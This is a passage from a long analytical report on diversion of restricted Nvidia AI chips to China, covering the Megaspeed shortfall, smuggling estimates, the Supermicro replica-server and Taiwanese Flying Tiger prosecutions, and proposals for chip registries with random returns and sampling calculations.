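Some chips may have been in buildings Nvidia did not visit. The sites Nvidia described to US officials differed from Megaspeed's public account of its facilities. Nvidia named eight data centre operators whose sites it had visited, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, Stanciuc reports. Nvidia declined to comment on this. Unless the equipment left those two operators after the visits, Nvidia's list of sites contains errors, and the 86,000 is in doubt as well as the 50,000.

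The evidence for diversion has grown, but it is indirect. In November 2026 Bloomberg examined filings for a 96 million yuan loan and found the serial number of a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre, the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg identified the manufacturer, Gigabyte Technology of Taiwan, by entering the number in a public warranty database. Megaspeed had used renderings of the same project in a 2024 investor presentation that did not say it was in China. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the rack as collateral, has said that it provides services to Megaspeed and that the relationship is limited to ordinary commercial cooperation.

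This reconciliation works in the other direction, from a unit on the floor back to the records. The next step would be to find out who first bought the rack, but Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted chips to the site. Press reports suggest that Megaspeed bought from the server maker Aivres and directly from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI, so a Gigabyte rack may well have reached Shanghai through someone else. Even if it came from Megaspeed, a single rack would account for only 72 of the missing chips.

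Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that such systems are too large and heavy to smuggle. If all 50,000 chips were in racks of 72, they would fill almost 700 racks weighing more than 1,000 tonnes in total. A single shipment of that size would be hard to hide, but a smuggler could split it into many smaller ones. Taiwanese prosecutors allege that one group moved 74 Blackwell servers into China by sea, air and road. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* quotes a text message in which a defendant asks for a forklift.

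Storage and timing could therefore explain the entire gap without any wrongdoing, but only if the warehouses held about 32,500 chips. Nvidia has not said how many it found there.

### Ownership, permission and the investigations

The US investigation began before Bloomberg's comparison. According to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026), Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out an end-use check, a visit to establish who is using exported goods and for what. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took charge of the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that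 the joint statement does not identify the items or legal provisions at issue.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in the same month as the visit, but hardware worth more than $800 million still reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which relays shipping records reported by the New York Times. Most of the hardware was listed as containing Blackwell chips. The period includes November 2025, so this total may count some of the same chips as Bloomberg's $787 million for that month. Nvidia says the block remains in place and has not explained the shipments. It also says it asked the US government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. Because the block was Nvidia's own decision, a shipment could violate it without violating export law.

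Megaspeed's ownership could matter more than the missing chips. If it had an ultimate parent in China, its chips would have needed licences even in Malaysia, and all 136,000 would have been unauthorised even if an inspector had found every one. Nvidia says Megaspeed is owned and operated entirely outside China and has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, reported in September 2026 "a web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties" to China. These possible ties do not establish a Chinese parent, but they conflict with Nvidia's simpler account.

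Accounts also conflict on when Alice Huang left Megaspeed. She left in November 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*. But US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left that August.

Megaspeed has rejected the allegations throughout. In December 2025 it called Bloomberg's report misleading and said that inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities, and by Nvidia, had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Malaysia's trade ministry also said then that it had no clear evidence of violations. By November 2026 the ministry was working with customs officials to establish whether anyone had re-exported the imported chips. Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating suspected breaches of domestic law. The investigation was still open a year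 later.

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, ended Megaspeed's contract in Malaysia and gave the 68.4 megawatts of power to another tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for roughly 45,000 chips. A third of the imported stock may therefore have had to move, and any list of locations from 2025 is probably out of date.

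On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. BIS will refuse these licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. The listing covers everything subject to US export regulations, so it should also cover the spare parts that Nvidia says Commerce had let it keep sending.

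On 12 November, shortly before the listing, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. The census could settle much of the matter. To be convincing, it would need to start from the suppliers' serial numbers instead of Megaspeed's own register, include the contents of unopened boxes, and account for chips that have left. It would also need to cover all the sites at nearly the same time, so that chips could not be moved between them and counted twice. Because Megaspeed is the law firm's client, outsiders will want to see the serial numbers as well as the conclusion. In early December the company said its internal investigation was under way and declined to comment further.

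### From one company to a national total

In principle, the same subtraction could measure all smuggling of advanced chips into China. Researchers would take the number of advanced chips sold for use outside China and subtract the number that inspectors could find outside China, allowing for chips that were scrapped or lawfully exported. But nobody knows how many chips inspectors would find, since even BIS does not hold current stock lists. Researchers instead start from known smuggling cases and estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected.

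The most detailed such estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one of Nvidia's older H100 chips, measured by the speed of 8-bit calculations. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips equal about 111,000 H100-equivalents because most are assumed to be Blackwells. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

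Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and combines the results. The diversion estimate looks at chips leaving legitimate supply chains. It begins with a list of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged Super Micro scheme contributes 141,000 and Megaspeed 111,000, so two unresolved cases supply nearly nine-tenths of the evidence. The model then makes two adjustments:

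**smuggled total ≈ alleged total × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light**

It allows anything from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 chips to have reached China, and between half and all of the Super Micro servers. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, come to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's central assumptions are that 80 per cent of what is reported is accurate and that 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light:

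**191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000**

The full model draws each value at random from a range, thousands of times over, and its median for this method is about 530,000. The result depends most on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI uses a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end). In the rough calculation, a rate of 10 per cent gives about 1.5 million and a rate of 80 per cent gives about 190,000. The central value of 25 per cent comes from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no measured detection rate for chip smuggling.

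This rough estimate of China's smuggled computing power depends heavily on whether Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. If none did, the estimate falls to about 435,000 H100-equivalents. If all did, it rises to about 790,000. A reliable count of the chips in some Southeast Asian warehouses could therefore move the estimate by about 350,000 H100-equivalents. That is several times the computing power of Megaspeed's own chips, because the model treats each detected case as a sample of others that nobody has detected.

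The resale estimate is based on reporting by journalists who counted sellers of restricted chips in China and asked about the size of their deals. For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It assumes these sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade and adds an allowance for the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

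Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion side. It acknowledges that this raises the combined median and narrows the range. The final figures therefore look somewhat more precise than either method alone supports.

Other estimates are broadly similar. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work into 2025 and estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's resale method also borrows from Grunewald and Fist, including their assumptions about the number of sellers and the volume each handles. If those assumptions are wrong, all three estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

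C4ADS counted only what it could document. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. At the same price per chip, about $30,000, the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips. Epoch AI's median, measured in chips rather than computing power, is 466,000.

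The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand because they measure different things. C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly and searched about six months of government records, so it says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Epoch AI estimates everything that entered China over two years, including shipments that left no public trace. Its case list also includes large allegations from indictments and press investigations, whereas C4ADS treats Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports as an ownership question and does not count them among its diverted shipments. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a detection rate, because customs officers might still open a crate of AI chips that C4ADS missed because a smuggler had labeled it as ordinary computer parts.

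## Two Supermicro cases: replica servers and a site too small for its order

Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips at Megaspeed than customs records showed. Supermicro, formally Super Micro Computer, is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. US prosecutors allege that three men connected with it, helped by others, sent servers to China and hid the shortfall by leaving replicas in a warehouse for inspectors to find. A separate Taiwanese prosecution concerns a buyer that ordered 130 Supermicro servers for a data centre without enough electricity to run them.

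One of the three US defendants has pleaded guilty. The charges against the others, and the Taiwanese charges, are reported here as allegations.

### The alleged route to China

A federal court in Manhattan unsealed the US indictment on 19 March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who sat on its board and was senior vice-president of business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

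In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which it calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes to be sent to China. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to send them there.

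Much of the paperwork for these sales could have been accurate, because Company-1 did order the servers and Supermicro did deliver them. A reviewer who traced a sample through the purchase order, waybill and receiving log might have found that every quantity matched. The false statement was that Company-1 was the end user, and the servers' journey to China began after the last of these documents was completed.

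Prosecutors say that Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The US Attorney's Office gives a value for the diverted servers in only one period, from late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth at least $510 million, about a fifth of the purchases, allegedly went to China. The office says that "massive quantities" went to China over the whole scheme but gives no total. News reports, including Scannell's for CNN, often treat the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted servers.

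The number of machines is also uncertain. Megaspeed's November 2025 batch was priced at $45,000 a chip. At that price, $510 million would buy about 11,000 chips, or 1,400 servers with eight chips each, and the full $2.5 billion would buy about 55,000 chips in 6,900 servers. The true numbers may be higher, because the indictment covers H100, H200 and B200 chips, and the older ones cost less. In a parallel release from the U.S. Department of Justice, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers". That is hard to reconcile with the dollar amounts, since even 999 servers would have to cost more than $500,000 each to reach $510 million.

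Company-1 accounted for about one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

### What each check compared

Supermicro's compliance team did react to Company-1's growing orders. It put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted and to weaken the audits. The group prepared different evidence for each check:

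| Check | What the group allegedly supplied | What a checker could compare | What that comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro's internal approval of the sales | False records and messages naming Company-1 as end user | One document with another | Who would actually receive the servers |
| Supermicro's review of Company-1's data centre space | False lease agreements | The space on the leases with the size of the orders | Whether the landlord had agreed to the leases, and whether the space existed |
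| Supermicro's audit, August 2025 | Non-working replicas in a warehouse rented by Company-1 | The number and appearance of the machines with the sales records | Whether the machines worked |
| Commerce Department check, December 2025 | Some of the same replicas, with labels and serial-number stickers on machines and boxes | The numbers on the stickers with the numbers of the servers sold | Whether each sticker was on the machine it came with |

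The US Attorney's Office describes the staging in detail but not what the inspectors did when they arrived, so the third column gives what the evidence would have allowed. The December visit was a post-shipment verification, a government check that exported goods are at their recorded location. The office calls the staging an attempt to pass this check but does not say whether it worked. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, the inspector did not see the real servers because they had already gone to China.

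Before that visit, Sun and a broker allegedly took replicas out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in Supermicro boxes. Warm air softens the glue, so a sticker comes off whole and can be reused. The boxes may have been easy to get, since anyone who repacks a server in an unmarked box has the original box left over.

If the group moved a sticker for every recorded server, a serial-number comparison would show no net or gross discrepancy. Labels that tear when peeled off would have made the swap harder, though a determined group could print new ones.

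Surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work, and the Justice Department published stills. An inspector visits for a few hours, usually on a date the host knows in advance, while a camera also records the days before. The footage helps only if someone outside the scheme can see it in time.

### Telling a replica from a working server

Prosecutors describe the replicas as non-working physical copies, so the simplest test is to plug one in and switch it on. A real server will start and list its chips. But an eight-chip server needs much more power than an ordinary wall socket provides, and a storage warehouse may not have a suitable supply, so the inspector may need to bring one or take the chosen machines to a data centre.

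A better forger would also plan for this. An ordinary computer hidden in the case could start up normally and display the names of eight Nvidia chips. Someone could also offer a real but older AI server with a newer one's sticker. The tests differ in which of these they catch:

| Test | Empty replica | Ordinary computer in a replica case | Older AI server with a moved sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the sticker | Passes | Passes | Passes |
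| Opening the case | Fails | Fails | May pass, unless the inspector knows the parts |
| Switching it on and reading the screen | Fails | Passes if its software lies | Passes if its software lies |
| Timing a heavy calculation | Fails | Fails | Fails if its chips are clearly slower |
| Attestation, compared with the exporter's list | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The network cable must be unplugged during the timed calculation, or the machine could pass the work to real chips elsewhere. Attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of identity, is the only test here that can link a particular chip to a particular sale. The others can show at most that a machine is some kind of capable AI server. Opening the replicas described in the indictment would probably have been enough to expose them, since a convincing interior would require eight large processor modules or good imitations of them.

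None of this helps if the host chooses which servers the inspector tests. A company could keep five working servers near the door and offer those for testing, with thousands of replicas stacked behind them. The inspector therefore has to choose the servers at random after arriving.

Even a thorough test shows only that a server was genuine and present on the day of the visit. The server could be shipped to China that night. An inspector can put a numbered seal on each server that passes, so that later inspectors only need to check the seal, but the seal doesn't stop anyone from moving the server between visits. Some of the replicas in this case allegedly stood in for servers at both the August and December checks. If the August auditor had sealed them without switching any on, the December inspector would have found intact seals on the same replicas.

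### Who chose the auditor

Technical tests also depend on an auditor who wants to run them. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to control access during the audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. According to prosecutors quoted by The Next Web, the Supermicro auditor who should have been on site at a separate inspection was "offsite, entertaining himself at the front company's expense".

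Supermicro described Chang as a sales manager. Liaw worked in business development and was also a director. If the allegations are right, the people who gained from a sale had a say in who inspected the customer, what the inspector saw and whether a suspicious shipment could leave. Even an honest auditor might then see only what the sales side wanted them to see.

The holds and audits suggest that the compliance team had seen enough to stop shipments, although a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) called the scheme sophisticated and said that the compliance function apparently had not detected it. Senior colleagues allegedly had the influence to get the shipments moving again, which better replica detection would not have prevented. A company could require that only the compliance department can release a hold, and that any director or executive who asks for a release does so in writing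 to the board's audit committee.

If the customer pays for the auditor's hotel and dinners, the auditor has a reason to keep the visit pleasant. The exporter can pay these expenses itself, choose a different auditor each year and have that person report to someone with no sales target. A private company has no legal power to enter a customer's warehouse, so the exporter can also write a right of entry into the sales contract.

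False leases need a different check. An auditor who receives a lease from the tenant should find the landlord's contact details independently and ask the landlord whether the agreement exists. A phone call may expose a crude forgery, but it will not help if the landlord is part of the scheme. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors charged an employee of a data centre operator.

### An order for 130 servers in Taiwan

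On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged managers at several companies over the sale of Supermicro servers to China. The servers contained the B300, another of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists eight defendants, while Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* lists nine. The ninth is probably the head of an electronics company, whom prosecutors charged in a related case over false invoices that allegedly hid the proceeds.

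The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller that was supposed to place the purchased servers with Chief Telecom, which rents out data centre space. The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of a Supermicro distributor, a Chief Telecom project manager and the head of a customs clearance firm. Prosecutors charged them with breach of trust and forgery. These offences concern disloyalty to an employer and false documents, so the case may depend more on who deceived whom than on how a chip is classified.

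According to the prosecutors, Nvidia and Supermicro required buyers of these servers to be on Nvidia's approved list, document the end user and the purpose, and agree not to resell. For any order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from both companies also had to inspect the site and verify the intended use.

Flying Tiger allegedly got onto the approved list by means that prosecutors have not disclosed. The defendants allegedly knew and hid that Chief Telecom had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. The Nvidia manager then allegedly asked his company to approve the order, claiming that the required verification was complete, and Supermicro agreed to the sale.

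| Transaction | Servers | Outcome alleged by prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Delivered to a Chinese buyer after the original buyer could not pay |
| Second | 64 | Delivered to Chinese buyers |
| Third | 64 | 8 delivered through Japan and Hong Kong, 56 seized in Taiwan |
| Total | 130 | 74 delivered, 56 seized |

These figures account for every server, unlike the Megaspeed records and the public figures for Company-1. The 66 servers in the first two transactions left in three batches, and 50 of them travelled through Indonesia. If each server held eight chips, 592 chips reached China and the authorities stopped another 448.

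Flying Tiger's head, who was still at large when prosecutors filed the charges, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 completed resales. That is about $286,000 a server, which would have paid for many false documents.

The site inspection rule was sensible, and it involved two companies, so one could catch the other's mistakes. But it relied on sales staff at both, and prosecutors have charged sales or distribution managers at both. Nvidia also appears to have accepted a statement that someone had inspected the site. A meter reading, dated photographs of the racks and the inspectors' names would have been harder to fake, and somebody outside sales could have reviewed them.

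The eight-server threshold also leaves a gap, because a buyer could split 130 servers into 17 orders of eight or fewer and never trigger an inspection. Nobody alleges that Flying Tiger did this. A seller can prevent it by counting all of a customer's orders for a site toward the threshold.

### Working out whether a site is big enough

Checking the capacity of a site takes only a few figures:

**power needed = number of servers × rated power of each × cooling factor**

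The rated power is the most that a server should draw. The cooling factor is the site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computers alone, and covers cooling and losses in the power supply. As an illustration, assume that a B300 server is rated at 14 kilowatts and that the factor is 1.3. The order would need

**130 × 14 kW × 1.3 ≈ 2,370 kW**

This works out to about 2.3 kilowatts per chip. That is higher than the 1.5 kilowatts assumed for Megaspeed because the B300 uses more electricity than older chips and this calculation assumes full load.

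Focus Taiwan's report gives no figure for the power available at Chief Telecom. Suppose that the buyer had a contract for 1,000 kilowatts, cooling included. The site could then run

**1,000 kW ÷ (14 kW × 1.3) ≈ 54 servers**

The site could not power the other 76 servers. Servers often draw less than their full rated power, as the buyer might point out, but even at an average of 10 kilowatts each and a cooling factor of 1.2, the site could run only 83. To run all 130, each server would have to average less than 7.7 kilowatts including cooling, well under half the original assumption. A shortfall that remains under such generous assumptions is a good reason to stop an order.

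The inspector has to check whether the power in the contract includes cooling. Some landlords sell power for the computers alone and provide cooling on top. Under such a contract, 1,000 kilowatts would support 71 servers, and applying the cooling factor would count cooling twice. The inspector should also subtract the power that existing equipment uses, and ask whether the buyer has shown the same contract to another supplier, because two suppliers could each approve an order for the same empty racks.

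A site can have enough power in total but too little at each rack. Many older data centres supply less than 14 kilowatts per rack, so they could not run even one of these servers at full load without new wiring and cooling. Bandwidth is weaker evidence. A company that serves thousands of online customers needs a large connection, but one that trains a model on data already in the building may need very little.

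A capacity check can show that a site cannot run all the servers under its present contract, but not that the buyer intends to divert them. The buyer may have a second site or be waiting for the electricity company to finish an upgrade, and Megaspeed's purchases before the May 2025 deadline show why a company might take delivery early. An honest buyer should be able to document either explanation, and the seller can hold back the surplus servers until it does.

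Passing the check proves even less, because a site with room for 130 servers may never receive them. An electricity meter is useful after delivery. At half load, the 130 servers and their cooling would use about 28,000 kilowatt-hours a day, while replicas would use none. Other computers could use as much, so the reading works best alongside a test of the machines themselves.

Company-1 should have been an easier case than Flying Tiger because its orders were so much larger. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed for Megaspeed, Company-1's roughly 55,000 chips would have needed about 83 megawatts, more than the 68.4 megawatts Megaspeed had rented from Bridge Data Centres. A company can forge a lease for any amount of space, but a power supply of that size requires a substation and a grid connection, which the electricity company would know about. Even if Company-1 had said the servers were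 in storage, an auditor could have asked when and where it planned to plug them in.

### Supermicro's response and the court cases

On the day the court unsealed the indictment, Supermicro (2026) said that it was not a defendant, had put Liaw and Chang on leave and had ended its relationship with Sun. A week later its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and had been a victim of deception. By then Liaw had resigned from the board, and Supermicro had cut ties with all three men and promoted Deanna Luna to acting chief compliance officer.

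In April the company announced a formal investigation by its independent directors into the alleged conduct and Supermicro's wider programme for complying with trade rules. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners were to help the directors. In August the company said that the investigation had found no evidence that current senior management knew of the scheme, according to Asianet Newsable's *Supermicro, Nvidia Reportedly Face DOJ Scrutiny In Separate Inquiries*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who was part of senior management until March.

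Supermicro's recent history gives some reason to want the evidence behind that conclusion. In 2024 Hindenburg Research, a short-selling firm, accused the company of accounting irregularities and export control breaches, and its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned soon afterwards. An independent committee then found no evidence of fraud, according to The Next Web. The alleged sales to Company-1 also began in 2024. The committee may have looked only at the accounts, and its finding did not establish that the servers were where the customers said they were.

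The changes announced in March and April concern people and oversight, and could address the alleged pressure on the compliance team. They do not by themselves change what an auditor does in a warehouse, so detecting the replicas would require further changes, such as switching on a sample of machines.

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, which is one more count than he faced in March. The court will sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, and Chang, who has not appeared in court.

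On 13 November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that it was also investigating Supermicro and that the company had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The inquiry concerns possible false declarations about server purchases. Supermicro says it has been responsive to Singapore and has cooperated fully with US and Taiwanese officials.

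Manhattan prosecutors are also examining whether entities linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped smuggle Supermicro products into China. The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* attributes this to one unnamed person and says it is unclear whether the inquiry is connected to any case already in court. Supermicro says that Megaspeed has never been its customer. Megaspeed could still have bought Supermicro products through a reseller, in which case it might not appear on Supermicro's customer list.

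## Chip registries with random inspections and returns

The inspectors who visited Company-1's warehouse could start from a list of the servers that Supermicro had sold it. BIS has no such list once a buyer resells its chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposes creating one. BIS would keep a central registry of exported AI chips and their owners. Every two weeks it would pick some chips at random and require their owners to produce them, in most cases by mailing them to a nearby US trade office.

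### What the registry would hold

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) proposes a leaner version, with draft regulations that BIS could adopt under its existing powers and budget. Whoever owned the chips before a transfer would report any change of owner or location that involved a foreign company or address. The report would be a spreadsheet with a row for each item.

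| Field | What the 2025 draft asks for | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The most tamper-resistant identifier that an inspector can read on the device | Picking out one chip |
| Cryptographic identity | No separate field | Telling the chip from another one with the same sticker |
| Owner | Name, address and telephone number after the transfer | Knowing who must produce the chip |
| Site | The same details for whoever owns or runs the location | Knowing where to look |
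| Status | Whether the owner has declared the chip lost | Keeping lost chips out of the current stock |
| Dates | When the transfer should start and finish | Explaining chips in transit |

Adding the cryptographic identity should be feasible, because advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key. The manufacturer would have to give the registry the matching public key, which lets an inspector check a chip's reply but does not let anyone forge one. Belfield suggests that a basic registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (which makes Nvidia's chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would cover most new chips and some of the largest owners, but not the small resellers that handle many smuggled chips.

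The registry also has to track what happens to the chips. The 2025 draft sets a threshold of more than 100 items in any three-month period, which exempts small traders from the paperwork. In the worked example, only the first delivery to the hypothetical data centre would exceed this threshold.

| Event | Change the registry needs | Report under the 2025 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips arrive in 125 servers | New owner and site | Yes |
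| 5 faulty chips go to a repairer | New site, same owner, status "in repair" | No, too few |
| 3 replacements arrive | New serial numbers, linked to the old ones | No, too few |
| 40 chips move to another approved site | New site | No, too few |
| The owner sells 40 chips to a local reseller | New owner, and probably a new site | No, too few |
| The owner scraps a chip on the premises | Status "scrapped" | No, because neither owner nor location changes |

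The threshold may be looser than it looks because it counts items in export category 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies containing advanced chips. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, an owner could move 800 chips a quarter without telling BIS. The stricter 2023 proposal called for a report whenever an owner resold, destroyed or lost a chip, and reconciliation needs that fuller coverage.

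Reports would also lag behind transfers. They are due by the end of the month after the transfer, so a seller need not report a 1 March sale to BIS until 30 April. In the meantime, BIS might order the seller to produce a chip that it had lawfully sold weeks earlier. The draft also covers only transfers after a start date, which leaves out chips already abroad until their next transfer. BIS could include these chips by requiring owners to declare existing stock when the registry opens.

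Making the previous owner report a sale gives it a reason to comply. Under the chain of custody that Belfield describes, the last recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip, so a seller that fails to report a sale remains answerable for what the buyer does. A dishonest seller could still name a shell company as the buyer. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes a similar point about end-use certificates, which are statements by the people who would have something to hide. Requiring the buyer to confirm each entry separately would help, and BIS could then check that the buyer exists.

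### Returning a chip within 48 hours

Avellar and Grunewald develop the return procedure in more detail. BIS or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers from the registry, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send each chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or Commercial Service office. The owner would have to use an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, whose records show where the parcel started. Staff would check the chip against the registry, look for tampering and send it back. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock in the meantime.

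Meeting the short deadline is good evidence, but not proof, that the chip was already in the country. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could carry a chip back and post it locally. The smuggler would have to persuade the Chinese buyer to take the chip out of a working server, then get it through customs, all on a day's notice. Someone might manage this once, but doing it for every request would be expensive and risky.

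Returns also avoid several problems with visits. The owner cannot steer the inspector away from certain racks, and a warehouse's lack of electricity no longer prevents a test. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the Supermicro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection, which would not help an owner who had to deliver the chips to an embassy.

Serial-number swapping is a more serious threat to returns than replicas like those in the Supermicro case. Suppose an owner has secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips, and BIS requests one of the 500. The owner can put that chip's serial number on one of the 9,500 it still has and send in a genuine, working chip of the right model with the right label. Embassy staff might notice fresh glue, but checking the chip's cryptographic identity would be far more reliable. CNAS budgets for a camera and a plug-in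 scanner at each office, and the scanner matters more because it can read the chip's ID.

Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns as highly effective, based on their own judgement rather than a trial. They also class the method as novel, meaning nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

### How many chips BIS would need to check

Suppose the registry lists N chips, d of them are missing, and BIS requests n. Write C(N,n) for the number of different samples of n chips that BIS could draw from N. A sample misses the problem only if all its chips come from the N − d that are still there, and C(N−d,n) samples fit that description. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of drawing at least one missing chip is

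**P = 1 − C(N−d,n) / C(N,n)**

If 2 of 10 chips are missing and an inspector checks 3 at random, 56 of the 120 possible samples contain no missing chip. The chance of detection is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 per cent.

For a registry of 10,000 chips, a 95 per cent chance of detection requires the following samples:

| Chips missing | Share of the registry | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 59 |
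| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips missing and very little on the size of the registry. If 5 per cent of a million chips were missing, 59 checks would still be enough. If BIS checks 59 chips from a registry of 10,000 and finds them all, it has good evidence against a loss of 500 or more but almost none against a loss of 10. A loss of 500 or more would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time.

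This makes sampling a poor way to find small discrepancies. The data centre in the worked example could not explain 4 of its 958 chips. An inspector would need to check 505 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 4, so counting every chip would be simpler.

A few random requests would probably detect a large loss. Suppose BIS had held the serial numbers of all 136,000 chips in Megaspeed's customs total, and that 50,000 of them were missing. Seven random requests would have had a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the chips were sitting in warehouses, as Nvidia says, Megaspeed could have sent in all seven, which would have been strong evidence in its favour.

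CNAS designed its programme for losses on this scale. It assumed a world stock of 1 million exported chips and asked how many BIS would need to check to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 10,000 had gone, roughly enough for a large training cluster. Its formula is

**n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − d/N)**

which gives about 230. Repeating the exercise every six months takes about 460 checks a year, or roughly one chip in every 2,000. The formula treats each draw as if BIS put the chip back before choosing the next one. This makes little difference when the sample is a tiny part of the stock, but for 10 missing chips in 10,000 at 95 per cent it asks for about 2,995 checks instead of 2,590.

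The same paper says that smuggling should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, but its programme is too small to detect a breach of that limit reliably. Detecting 100 missing chips among a million with the same 90 per cent confidence would take about 23,000 checks every six months, or 46,000 a year, and CNAS budgets for 30,000 a year. The programme could still show that nobody had diverted enough registered chips to build a large cluster.

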